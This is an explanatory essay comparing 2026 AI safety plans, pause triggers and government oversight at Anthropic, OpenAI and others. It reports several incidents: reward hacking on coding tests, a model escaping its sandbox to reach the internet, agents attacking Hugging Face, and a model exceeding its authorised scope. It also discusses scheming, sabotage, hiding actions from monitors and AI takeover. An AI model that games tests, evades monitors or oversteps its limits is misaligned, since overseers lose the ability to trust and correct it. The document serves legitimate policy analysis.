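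Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found that the model was exploiting flaws in the scoring of coding tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

The essay largely abandons rigorous arguments that a model is safe and relies instead on about six imperfect audits, in the hope that together they will catch what any one of them misses. How much assurance these audits provide depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Suppose that each of six audits misses half of all misaligned models, that their misses are unrelated, and that an aligned model always passes. Together they would miss only one misaligned model in 64. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 1.5% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred does, the figure rises to about 61%, because the developer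 will test many more misaligned models for each aligned one, giving them more chances to slip through.

Retraining can favour models that happen to evade the audits. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the audits might plausibly repeat the cycle of auditing and retraining thousands of times without much harm, while one with only two or three might run into trouble after a few rounds. It also expects the approach to start failing once systems are substantially superhuman. Existing training methods might no longer produce an aligned model, and a model might find ways past the audits that no human tester had imagined. By then, Anthropic hopes to have automated researchers to work on the problem.

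Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is much more concrete. It forms one part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which also provides for Risk Reports and external review. On 19 October 2026 the roadmap contained these goals:

| Area | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Propose how governments can support independent evaluators working inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
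| Safeguards | Build a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| Internal monitoring | Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from staff or models | 1 January 2027 |
| Policy | Publish options for governments to influence the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
| Security | Complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements | 1 July 2027 |
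| Alignment | None at present | None |

Until that day, Anthropic had an alignment goal with a target date of 1 October. *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company was to keep Claude's constitution (its published account of how the model should behave) up to date, check training data against it, assess each major model for misalignment and search thoroughly for flaws in its own arguments that its models are aligned. Anthropic reports that it did most of this, but tested those arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routine use of a new check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It has retired the goal while it considers which goals would be most effective.

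Anthropic is still working on alignment and still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits when AI can automate research. But it thinks AI could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and by October it had no dated alignment goal for the months before then. When the roadmap first appeared, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that its contents were "public goals" and not commitments. The change log at least lets outsiders see what Anthropic dropped and why, which few other plans allow.

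Progress on some goals has been better. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could match the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days each time, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

Anthropic has made slower progress on isolating its systems, which matters for plans that rely on guarded data centres, such as Plan A. In May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on the physical security needed to match.

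### OpenAI: learning from failures in use

OpenAI's planned automated AI researcher is also central to its hopes for safety. Shah and colleagues contrast their approach with OpenAI's 2022 strategy of automating alignment research. They would automate this research when they can to speed it up, but automation is not their main aim. One reason for caution is that an automated researcher can also make AI more capable, and its progress there is easier to check. A higher test score is easy to see, whereas a mistaken theory of alignment can look convincing. Capabilities may therefore gain more than safety unless OpenAI deliberately gives safety a large share of the automated researcher's work.

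*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. They appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access and gave users more control over the model.

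This is mixed evidence for Anthropic's bumpers. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that thorough testing before release might have caught essentially every natural case of misalignment it had seen. OpenAI's tests missed some failures, though those tests may have been less thorough than the audits Anthropic had in mind. Monitoring the model in limited use, which Anthropic treats as a backup, revealed the failures. Such monitoring works when the first failures are visible and small enough to survive.

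OpenAI took a similar approach to training in August, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a hold on the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Meanwhile, OpenAI would train and test at a smaller scale to gather "more evidence of alignment". It was also expanding its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. Altman told a journalist, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that OpenAI had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. Looking for problems in small runs is cheaper and safer, but it will not reveal a problem that appears only at full scale.

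In September OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue, rather than waiting until release. This makes sense for models that do AI research, since they could cause serious harm inside the company before any customer used them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, doesn't go as far. It applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal use, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

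### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

The other leading developers have published much less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, seven outside reviewers graded them on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June.

Meta's safety framework includes provisions on loss of control, but the institute urges the company to set up a way of auditing whether it follows them. xAI also has a framework, but the institute found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing a model, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the three Chinese companies in the index, have published no safety framework. The reviewers call relying on government guidance alone "complete passivity", although they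 credit Z.ai with some safety research of its own and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about misalignment in its models. They also accuse the leaders of the French company Mistral of playing down the risks.

The reviewers marked each company's preparations for existential risk separately. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary gives these grades:

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
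|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute also writes that no company scores above C- for existential safety. This is consistent with the table, but the highest grade there is D+, so the statement makes the results sound better than they are.

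Reviewers judged the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate" and questioned their reliance on interpretability and on reading chains of thought, because "detection is not prevention". This objection is strong against a company that only monitors its models but weaker against Anthropic's proposal to retrain a model after a warning, unless the retraining teaches the model to hide its behaviour.

The index is useful for showing who has published what, and one recommendation looks well judged in hindsight. The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before using a model widely inside the company, and the failures OpenAI reported in July arose in internal use. But the grades do not measure the chance of a catastrophe, and a company may have plans that the reviewers never saw. The institute publishes only averages, so a D+ could mean that the reviewers agreed or that some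 gave a B and others an F. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and some hold strong public views. David Krueger, for example, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The evidence ends before OpenAI slowed its training in August and before Anthropic retired its alignment goal.

### Handover

Handover is the point at which people let AI do safety research or make decisions without checking each step. The stakes depend on what they hand over. A company can discard bad research, but it may be unable to take back control from AIs that manage its data centres and train their own successors.

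Almost every plan depends on some form of handover because human researchers are too slow and too few. If AI speeds up its own development, a team that checks every result will fall behind and eventually not understand the results well enough to check them. A company that refuses to hand over must therefore stop at a level its staff can still supervise, and it cannot stop for long if its lead over competitors is short.

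Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap, a supplement to *AI 2040*, works through this problem for a company in Plan C. They call it a very rough draft. The company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and is willing to give up a lot to slow down. It prepares until AI makes its research labour about three times as productive, then uses its AIs for safety work while guarding against them. It stops raising their general capabilities once they could take over the management of AI development if they were aligned. It spends most of its remaining lead making them trustworthy, then hands that management over to them, including decisions about strategy. When to stop is a trade-off, because more capable AIs are more useful for safety research but also more dangerous.

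Greenblatt and Larsen's greatest worry before handover is that misaligned AIs will secretly shape the aims of their successors. They also fear that the AIs will sabotage safety research, so that people end up trusting systems that have fooled them. The company would look for evidence in three ways:

- Control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards would hold against a model that was trying to defeat them.
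- Experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, to see which methods detect or correct the problem.
- Behavioural tests of whether the AIs accept correction and can do the hardest work they would inherit, including research that has no answer key.

A misaligned AI could fake good results on the behavioural tests, so the company has to deal with such "scheming" first. It also keeps some tests out of training to see whether good behaviour carries over to them. The company's standard is that each generation of AIs should make the next one better aligned, wiser and more competent. If the first generation falls a little short, its faults could grow with each successor.

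Greenblatt and Larsen do not claim that a few months would be enough, and they write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their own plan. They also expect real companies to behave less sensibly, making AI more capable without ever deciding to hand over, until people are too slow to follow what is happening. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that competition will push people out of the loop once they stop contributing to it. On this view, promising to keep a human in the loop does not prevent handover and may only make it happen unnoticed.

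The alternatives don't suit a company with a short lead. It could pause, let others overtake it and give them its safety research, though they might not use it. It could also try to emulate human brains in software, so that human minds could work at the speed of AI. The roadmap's very tentative estimate for this is three to five years, assuming a vast effort and a great deal of AI labour.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. The first three are that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from causing one, and that it is trustworthy. The fourth, for much more powerful AI, defers to credible AI advisers. Someone still has to establish that the advisers are credible, using evidence that people can judge for themselves. This makes the case for a full handover hard to assess,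 and the plans differ on what evidence would be enough.

| Plan | What AI would take over | Evidence before it does |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A growing share of supervision and safety research | Stress tests, control evaluations and a safety case |
| Anthropic's bumpers | Much of AI safety research | Several different audits with no remaining warning signs |
| OpenAI | Research tasks, under human direction for now | Smaller training runs, tests and limited internal use |
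| *AI 2040* roadmap, Plan C | Management of AI development, including strategy | Scheming ruled out as far as possible, then good results on behavioural tests |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | A "sovereignty layer" that people could no longer shut down | Years of research by closely guarded AIs, with a longer pause if alignment remains unsolved |

OpenAI's experience in July is a reason to prefer handing over to AIs in stages. Its tests missed failures that appeared once people used the model, but the company could still withdraw access and retrain the model. After a full handover, doing so would require the AIs' consent.

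## When to pause, and who decides

A company that can still withdraw a model must also notice the danger in time and be willing to act. A trigger is meant to settle both points in advance. It has five parts: an indicator to measure, a threshold, someone with the authority to declare that a model has crossed it, a required action, and a condition for resuming.

A rule that OpenAI described in August 2026 has four of the five. Software monitors training runs and tests in which the company's more capable models use tools. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is strict because work stops when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI published no matching rule for restarting. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on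 the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that by November OpenAI had a central control that could halt the output of research models within 35 seconds.

Stopping a company's main line of research is far more disruptive, and it takes preparation. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* recommends tying safety measures to warning signs in advance, since people can accept such a rule whether or not they expect the signs to appear. It also recommends that companies plan what their staff would do during a pause, to make pausing less disruptive. Some safeguards take too long to build if work starts only after the warning signs appear. A company might promise not to create a very dangerous model until it can protect the model from theft, but securing its data centres may require physical changes. If the company has not started early, it will either go ahead unsafely or stop while less careful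 rivals carry on.

The three leading companies specify the five parts to different degrees. The table covers one trigger from Anthropic, one from OpenAI, and Google DeepMind's whole framework.

| Part | Anthropic: automated research | OpenAI: cyberattacks | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Speed of AI progress, or ability to replace research staff | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Several dangerous capabilities, including manipulation |
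| Threshold | Double the earlier speed, with AI a plausible cause | A "Critical" level, defined in words | "Critical capability levels", defined in words |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board | Company leaders, with an advisory group and a board committee | Unclear who could halt a release without the executives |
| Required action | Delay, but only under conditions about competitors | Pause development | Reviewers say its pause pledge has weakened |
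| Condition for resuming | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loss of the lead | Further safeguards | A safety case, in its 2025 technical paper |

Anthropic has the most precise threshold and attaches the most conditions to acting on it. OpenAI's required action is simpler, but its leaders can override the advisory group, a power that the Future of Life Institute recommends removing. In at least two of the three companies, the executives who make the final decision on whether to stop would themselves lose out by stopping.

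### Detecting runaway progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to detect the strong form of recursive self-improvement. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, the threshold is crossed if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second test requires that overall capabilities are improving, or about to improve, at twice the earlier rate, and that it is plausible that much of the increase comes from automating research rather than from more staff or computing power.

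Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic requires the new rate to be double both the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

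Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July it considered a case where capabilities have been rising by 10 points a year on some index and continue to do so, but would now rise by only 5 without AI's help. AI has doubled the rate of progress in this case, but Anthropic decided that it would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend may well continue instead of accelerating. That is reasonable if the aim is to catch a runaway process. But it means that half of a company's progress could come from AI, and become increasingly hard to check, without setting off this part of the trigger.

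Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's research and development that AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company noted that its own models made the ratings.

That share could rise steeply without making progress much faster. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Progress would double this way only if half the work took no time. Progress could also double while the index hardly moved, if AI sped up work that people still lead or the company bought many more chips.

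Anthropic invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review internal data and interview staff. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed AI's help was much of the reason.

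This sounds almost exactly like the trigger, but it differs in two ways. First, it covers only well-specified tasks, which are one part of overall capability and probably the part that developers can most easily train for. Second, it makes the comparison with a year earlier, when AI was already helping, whereas the policy calls for a baseline without significant help. Correcting for the first difference might lower the estimate and correcting for the second might raise it, but nobody can observe how Anthropic would have progressed without Claude.

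The company also had trouble with an earlier version of the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. When the measurement is vaguer, the outcome depends more on who decides. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy, make the decision.

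### How often to test

Even a precise threshold fails if nobody checks it often enough. If a capability doubles every *d* months and a developer tests it every *t* months, it can grow between tests by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

With a doubling time of four months and a test every six, the growth between tests is 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times. A developer would have to set the alarm at about 35% of the dangerous level to be sure of catching the model before it reached that level. Testing every three months would cut the growth to about 1.7 times and allow an alarm at about 59%.

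Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in October 2024, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. It had just finished a round of tests three days late, and it found that the shorter interval led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. The longer interval makes sense if a rushed test would underestimate a model's capabilities by more than they can grow in the extra three months. That becomes less likely as progress speeds up. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a capability could grow eightfold between six-monthly tests, just when the trigger for runaway progress mattered most.

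One remedy is to tie testing to progress as well as to the calendar. The 2024 policy did this by requiring tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would trigger tests first. If it grows 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes less than four months, so tests would automatically become more frequent.

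Anthropic's current policy relies on Risk Reports every three to six months. The company must also publish additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But the 30-day period starts only when the company makes that determination, so a slow assessment delays the warning.

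### From a promise to a condition

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, contained the best-known promise to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models become too capable for its safeguards. The company could always revise the policy, but many readers took this as a promise to stop regardless of what anyone else did.

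Version 3, in February 2026, made the obligation depend on competitors. It now covers only models that cross the automated research threshold, and it applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
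- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation is likely to arise soon. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company is unlikely to have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The second situation does not hold if even one competitor at the frontier is careless or secretive. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The policy does not require it to stop when it is unsure, whereas under OpenAI's 30-minute rule doubt is a reason to stop.

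Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This argument is strong for dangers that any company could create. If a rival is about to release a model that helps people make biological weapons, a pause at Anthropic prevents little. The argument is much weaker for accidents with a company's own systems. OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face regardless of what its competitors were doing, and stopping them did not enable another company to cause that accident.

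The argument also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, though a pause might encourage others to follow or give governments a reason to act. Under its new policy, Anthropic remains free to pause even when no condition requires it, as it spelled out in April. The policy also makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse for going ahead. If a comparison with them plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, must both approve the Risk Report.

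OpenAI had added a competitor exception ten months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk".

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's company index concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pause pledges, and that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the reviewers have strong views on AI risk, which may explain the harsh tone. Those views don't cast doubt on the central finding about Anthropic, which is clear from the company's own documents.

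### What set off the pauses of 2026

Between July and November, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work several times, which gives some evidence of whether written triggers work.

| Start | What stopped | Cause | Length | Terms for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face | Varied, with many workloads still paused in mid-August | New controls, checked one workload at a time |
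| Summer | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Astra's possible Critical rating, and the July attack | Two weeks | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
| Summer | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| 20 September | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training gained limited internet access | 11 days | Attempted break-outs by AI agents, then repairs |
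| September | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Still held back on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |
| November | Anthropic's pretraining of its next frontier model | A stricter safety standard, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks, to January | Satisfactory progress on safety |

Only the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run were closely tied to a written trigger. OpenAI reached its finding about Astra on 7 August, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its announcement, the company gave both the attack and the Astra finding as reasons for the urgency, so it is unclear whether the framework alone would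 have been enough.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold for the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. This is consistent with a rule that requires safeguards rather than abandonment, but the rule's effectiveness then depends on how good the safeguards are. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had already reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains this rule.

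OpenAI began the September pause after a research model used a configuration error to get past the barriers around it, and the company stopped far more than that model's run. To test the repairs, it set teams of AI agents to break out of the research environment. They found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, some of which let them reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a modest standard, since it doesn't rule out escapes that take some effort.

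OpenAI itself judged that the standard had been met. It resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, so the public could not object beforehand. METR and Redwood Research had reported flaws from a separate pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified this.

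It is also unclear who inside OpenAI ordered the pauses. When OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, it planned to consult its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee after completing its own review. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. But it says only that the two bodies "may" be involved in reviewing and overseeing these decisions. Acting first and consulting later is sensible in an emergency. A decision to restart is rarely so urgent, so that would be the natural point to require the Safety and Security Committee's consent.

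The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows a gap in triggers based on capability. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, said the model was shelved because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such a fault in behaviour could be serious even in a model no more capable than its predecessor. The safety cases that OpenAI wants during training would close some of the gap, because a developer would have to justify continuing, rather than continuing until a trigger is met. But when OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, it was still writing the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules.

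Anthropic had a similar experience over the summer. In late July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, by contrast, followed no incident, and he did not claim that Anthropic had the lead that would have obliged it to wait. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In early December the delay was still in force, and Amodei had promised to extend it if progress by January was not good enough, which he and his colleagues will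 judge themselves.

This delay weakens the claim that competition prevents a company from slowing down alone. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in such a close race, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence of the long-run effect, especially for a company that had gone public eleven days earlier. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Both companies have shown that they will accept a delay of weeks, but neither has tested whether it would accept one of a year, which is closer to what the slower plans need.

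### Calls for a common pace

OpenAI described its August measures as "pacing model development". Fortune said the phrase echoed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter from employees that several leading safety experts had signed. OpenAI's pause, however, did not bind any other developer.

Amodei took up the same theme on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. ANI reported that month that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

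Others were less receptive. Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Trump rejected guardrails on AI other than a strong and smart president. Giving evaluators access won the most support. It was also the easiest step, since a company gives up some secrecy but doesn't risk its competitive position, as it could by coordinating the pace of development. No company had agreed to a joint limit by early December.

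Amodei turns to legislation in his second essay, which Lotz (2026) describes as a "Part Two" in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could stop either one, a decision now left to company executives.

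A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal for shared limits. Its first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, because the company finds that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. Perplexity would help show when a model was approaching that threshold, but it has serious faults as an indicator for rival companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admits scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. Amodei would have regulators decide when a company must stop, while OpenAI leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

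## What a national government's plan should contain

Amodei's proposal would make regulators responsible for stopping a dangerous training run. They would need to know the run was happening, be able to judge the danger, and have the legal power to stop it. They would also need a way to limit the damage if they acted too late.

Two American documents dated 2 June 2026 cover much of what a national plan should contain. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the company's proposals for federal law and institutions. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is an executive order on cyber defence and the testing of frontier models. The table compares proposals for each part of a government plan with what the United States had, or had ordered, by early December.

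| Part | Who proposes it | What the United States has or has ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of what happens inside developers | OpenAI, Amodei | Voluntary access to some models, and a reporting system in preparation |
| Capacity to evaluate models | OpenAI | Tests by agreement with companies, and classified tests of cyber capability |
| Chain of command | OpenAI, for the evaluating body | A temporary task force, with powers spread over several departments |
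| Emergency legal powers | Amodei, Barnett and Scher | Older laws on exports and defence production |
| Response and recovery | OpenAI, in outline | A clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Defence against misuse | OpenAI, the White House | Stronger protection for federal computer systems |
| Staff and money | OpenAI | More routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists |

### OpenAI's blueprint

The blueprint gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests some models before release by agreement with their developers. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and fund it properly. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. CAISI could hire quickly at competitive pay, and AI researchers could join temporarily. National security agencies would lend it experts and data on cyberattacks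 and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also have access to classified computers able to run frontier models.

Once CAISI had this capacity, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend improvements. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

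That last rule protects companies from a slow agency, but it would also let Congress weaken the safeguard by underfunding CAISI. Suppose the law allows 30 days, an evaluation occupies one team for 20 days and CAISI has two teams. If three companies submit models on the same day, CAISI will finish the third evaluation on day 40, ten days after that company is free to release its model. A third team would solve this. Another solution would be to block the release of a model until its evaluation is finished if early tests suggest it is dangerous, though companies would then have to wait longer when CAISI is understaffed.

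Denying CAISI a veto has some merit while it is still building expertise. A wrong decision to block a model would hold back a useful product, and officials with a veto could use it to punish a company they dislike. But publishing an unfavourable evaluation only deters a release if the embarrassment would hurt the developer more than a delay, which may not be true in a close race.

The blueprint's most useful proposal is to measure recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI calls potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade. Policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. CAISI would develop measures, developers would share their figures, and independent assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. The assessors would also examine how companies use their most capable models internally, which testing before public release would miss.

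Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would tell policymakers how fast AI was automating its own development, and they would consider whether to do more. The blueprint sets no threshold at which they would have to act. It also proposes a duty to report safety incidents, but only those involving deployed models. That duty would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that summer, because the agents responsible were still in testing.

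### What an official could do

Suppose a company tells the government that a model it uses internally has crossed the threshold for automated research, and that it intends to carry on. Officials could do little under the June executive order, which covers only cyber capabilities. If the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides that a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Those 30 days would never begin in this case, because the company plans no release. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

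Officials may have agreed on more detailed procedures with the companies in private. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models before release, and that only companies invited to take part would know the details. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to answer them, but it has less reason to withhold the rules on who decides and what happens after a bad result.

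The official's quickest option would be to ask the company to stop. In June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although Altman complained that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

If the company refused, the official would have to find a power in a law written for another purpose. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) ranks such powers by likely usefulness. It finds the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers particularly promising, but concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

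The government has since tried export controls. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains the probable legal route. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement by letter, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

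Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds this basis plausible but uncertain. The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer types a question. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter also targeted the models themselves instead of particular dangerous outputs. The Commerce Department's own export bureau has said that potential access does not count as a release, which would apply if the government was worried about outputs that did not yet exist.

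The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. According to Just Security, the government published neither its order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not tell who was right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

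The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

The government can therefore take a public model offline within hours, at least when the company complies. That would not help the official in the example much, because an export order could keep foreign staff, possibly including some of the people best able to make the model safe, from working on it while their American colleagues kept training it.

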